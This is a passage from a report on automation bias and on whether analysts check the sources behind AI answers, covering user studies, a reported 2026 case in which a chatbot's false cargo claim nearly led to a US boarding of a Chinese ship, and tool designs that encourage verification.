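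Showing sources helped modestly. More than two thirds of participants given three links still accepted the wrong answer, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked on a source got the right answer only 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't click. Since participants chose whether to click, some of that gap may reflect differences between those who clicked and those who didn't.

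Several features of the study probably made checking look less effective than it would be for an analyst. The links led to whole web pages, so participants had to find the relevant lines themselves. Kim and colleagues also deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, and the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. An analyst knows the subject and has a professional reason to be careful, but may be in more of a hurry than the participants, who spent about a minute and a half on a wrong answer that came with sources.

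Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. deepCOM, by contrast, did not significantly change the soldiers' confidence.

### Automation bias in a military task

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. An analyst using a question-answering tool could make the second mistake by dropping a line of inquiry because the tool replied that the documents contain no answer.

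*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied the first kind in a national security setting. It tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had a few seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

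People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most willing to follow its advice. They changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. If so, a short introductory course could make some analysts trust AI more.

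The figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure openness to advice more than bias. A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated the two. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also been to university. Cadets aren't analysts either, but they are closer to the people who will use such tools.

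For this comparison, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the features of each aircraft. The guide served roughly the same purpose as a source passage. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. The estimates for trials with wrong advice alone, adjusted for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

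Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, though they can't prove it. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot.

Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and civilians in 45.1 percent. The number of trials suggests that these figures include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they probably overstate distrust. Too much distrust can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

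Better tools may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. People who rarely catch a mistake presumably stop looking for one. With invented numbers, and passages that again expose 80 percent of errors, a better tool could leave more errors in the analyst's notes:

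4 wrong answers, 90% of passages read: 4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 1.12

2 wrong answers, 10% of passages read: 2 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = 1.84

### Analysts under pressure

A professor at the US National Intelligence University argued in the CIA's journal in June 2026 that analysts who are short of time or overworked may accept AI-generated text uncritically. Such text sounds authoritative, and generative models can produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. In her view, the analyst's job is shifting from interpreting evidence to evaluating an AI's interpretation of it.

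She thinks generative AI differs from earlier technology, which mostly gave analysts more data or processed it faster. A language model also influences how analysts frame a problem and which explanations they consider, often before they form a view. It tends to favour mainstream interpretations, although analysts are supposed to look for alternatives. Junior analysts may also learn less if they discuss their drafts with a model instead of a mentor.

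If she is right, checking passages solves only part of the problem. An analyst could ask a tool which side bombed a depot, read the passage carefully and confirm the answer. But the analyst has already assumed that a bomb caused the explosion, and the passage may contain nothing to contradict that.

Her article makes an argument without reporting a study or any figures on how often analysts accept AI text without checking. The experiments with cadets and civilians make the risk plausible but don't show how common it is among analysts, who learn to question their sources.

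She makes five proposals. Agencies should separate AI contributions from human ones in their reports and describe the prompts that analysts used. They should protect methods that encourage dissent, such as appointing a devil's advocate. Analysts should use several AI models together with their own judgement, so that they don't all reach the same conclusion, and should be trained in what AI gets wrong. Agencies should also keep audit logs, add validation steps, and review cases in which a judgement derived from AI led to a mistake.

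Disclosing that an analyst used AI would have a limited effect on checking, because a commander still wouldn't know whether the analyst opened the passages. An audit log could record that, if the tool's makers designed it to. It would also give the service its own figures on checking, instead of estimates from people on Prolific. But a log can show only that a passage was open on the screen, and analysts who know they are being timed may leave passages open without reading them.

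Using several models would help if they made different mistakes. But if they all receive the same passage and it is wrong, they will probably give the same wrong answer.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship. Officials then discovered that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

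According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion about what was on board. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion as a report in the usual format, and it circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made it look like any other report.

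Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air by the time officials found the error. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes an extract from a CNN article which says that officials found it just before the planned operation, when they "dug deeper" into the report and also learned that AI had helped to generate it. This suggests that the report had no clear label saying so, although the extract doesn't establish that.

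All of this comes from four anonymous sources. One of them called the report "entirely false" and judged that it "almost started a war". Schuler writes that CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, and that the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, didn't immediately comment either.

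Neither Schuler nor The Straits Times reports whether the chatbot showed the analyst any sources, whether the analyst opened them, or what kind of error the chatbot made. It may have misread an entry in the manifest, joined two unrelated facts, or made up a detail. A source passage would probably have exposed an invented item of cargo. It would have been less useful if the chatbot had correctly quoted an ambiguous description and then guessed what the item was for.

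The case therefore can't count as an example of an analyst ignoring a passage, but it shows that checking the underlying intelligence could still expose the error after the report had circulated. If the report had included the manifest entry next to the claim about nuclear components, any reader with the right clearance could have compared the two before the aircraft took off.

Schuler also notes CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output. Whether anyone checks a passage may therefore depend on the analyst's unit.

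### Designs that prompt checking

Telling people to question the AI doesn't seem to be enough. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT. They then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong, and had them try again. Only 3 of the 47 repeated answers changed, all from wrong to right. This is weak evidence because so few people took part, but it favours building the check into the tool.

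One simple option is to leave out the explanation. In the main experiment, people rejected the most wrong answers when Theta gave a short answer with sources and nothing else. deepCOM's short answers with a passage underneath are close to this. The drawback is that people also rejected more right answers, and a good tool gives many more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a tool is right 90 percent of the time and its users behave as Theta's did:

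sources only: 0.9 × 73.4% + 0.1 × 31.8% = 69.2% right in the end

sources and explanation: 0.9 × 79.9% + 0.1 × 23.1% = 74.2% right in the end

With the explanation, users do better overall, but they accept 7.7 wrong answers in every 100 questions instead of 6.8. The short version makes more sense when acting on a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, as when soldiers are about to board a ship. The choice would be easier if the explanation pointed to particular words in the passage, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

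A tool could also show the passage first and hold back its answer until the analyst has read the passage or typed their own answer. The analyst would then compare two answers instead of looking for reasons to agree with one. Ding and colleagues and Kim and colleagues always showed the AI's answer together with its sources, so we can't tell from their results whether the order matters. In both aircraft studies, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and most kept their answer. But every participant worked this way, so neither study had a comparison group.

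In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about an AI's output and verify it independently. They also found that explanations could increase misplaced trust if they were too simple or took too much mental effort. Showing a passage without an answer at least makes the analyst read it, but it also gives up some of the speed that makes the tool attractive.

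Warnings could direct an analyst's attention to the answers that most need checking. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and involved only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, many people missed the contradictions. Software could point out when an answer contradicts its passage, or when two passages contradict each other.

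A label showing how thoroughly a service has tested the tool might also help. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The label made almost no difference to the civilians. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the cadets were responding to a description unrelated to the quality of the advice. An agency would have to make sure its own labels were accurate.

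More citations might encourage checking too. In the study by Ding and colleagues, 58 percent of the participants who got five citations per answer looked at a citation at least once, compared with 25 percent of those who got one. But participants with five citation numbers on the screen were also more likely to move the mouse over one by accident, so this is weak support for adding more.

The strictest design requires sign-off, meaning that analysts must confirm that the passage supports an answer before they can copy it into a report. None of these experiments tested sign-off, and analysts could easily tick a box without reading the passage. The deepCOM soldiers had to name a source, which was a milder version of the same rule with the same weakness. A tool that asked analysts to highlight the words that support the answer would be harder to get around, and a second person could check those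 words in a few seconds.

Sign-off would also add 20 minutes for the 40 answers in the invented example, at half a minute per passage. A service could limit the requirement to claims a commander might act on, such as what a ship is carrying.
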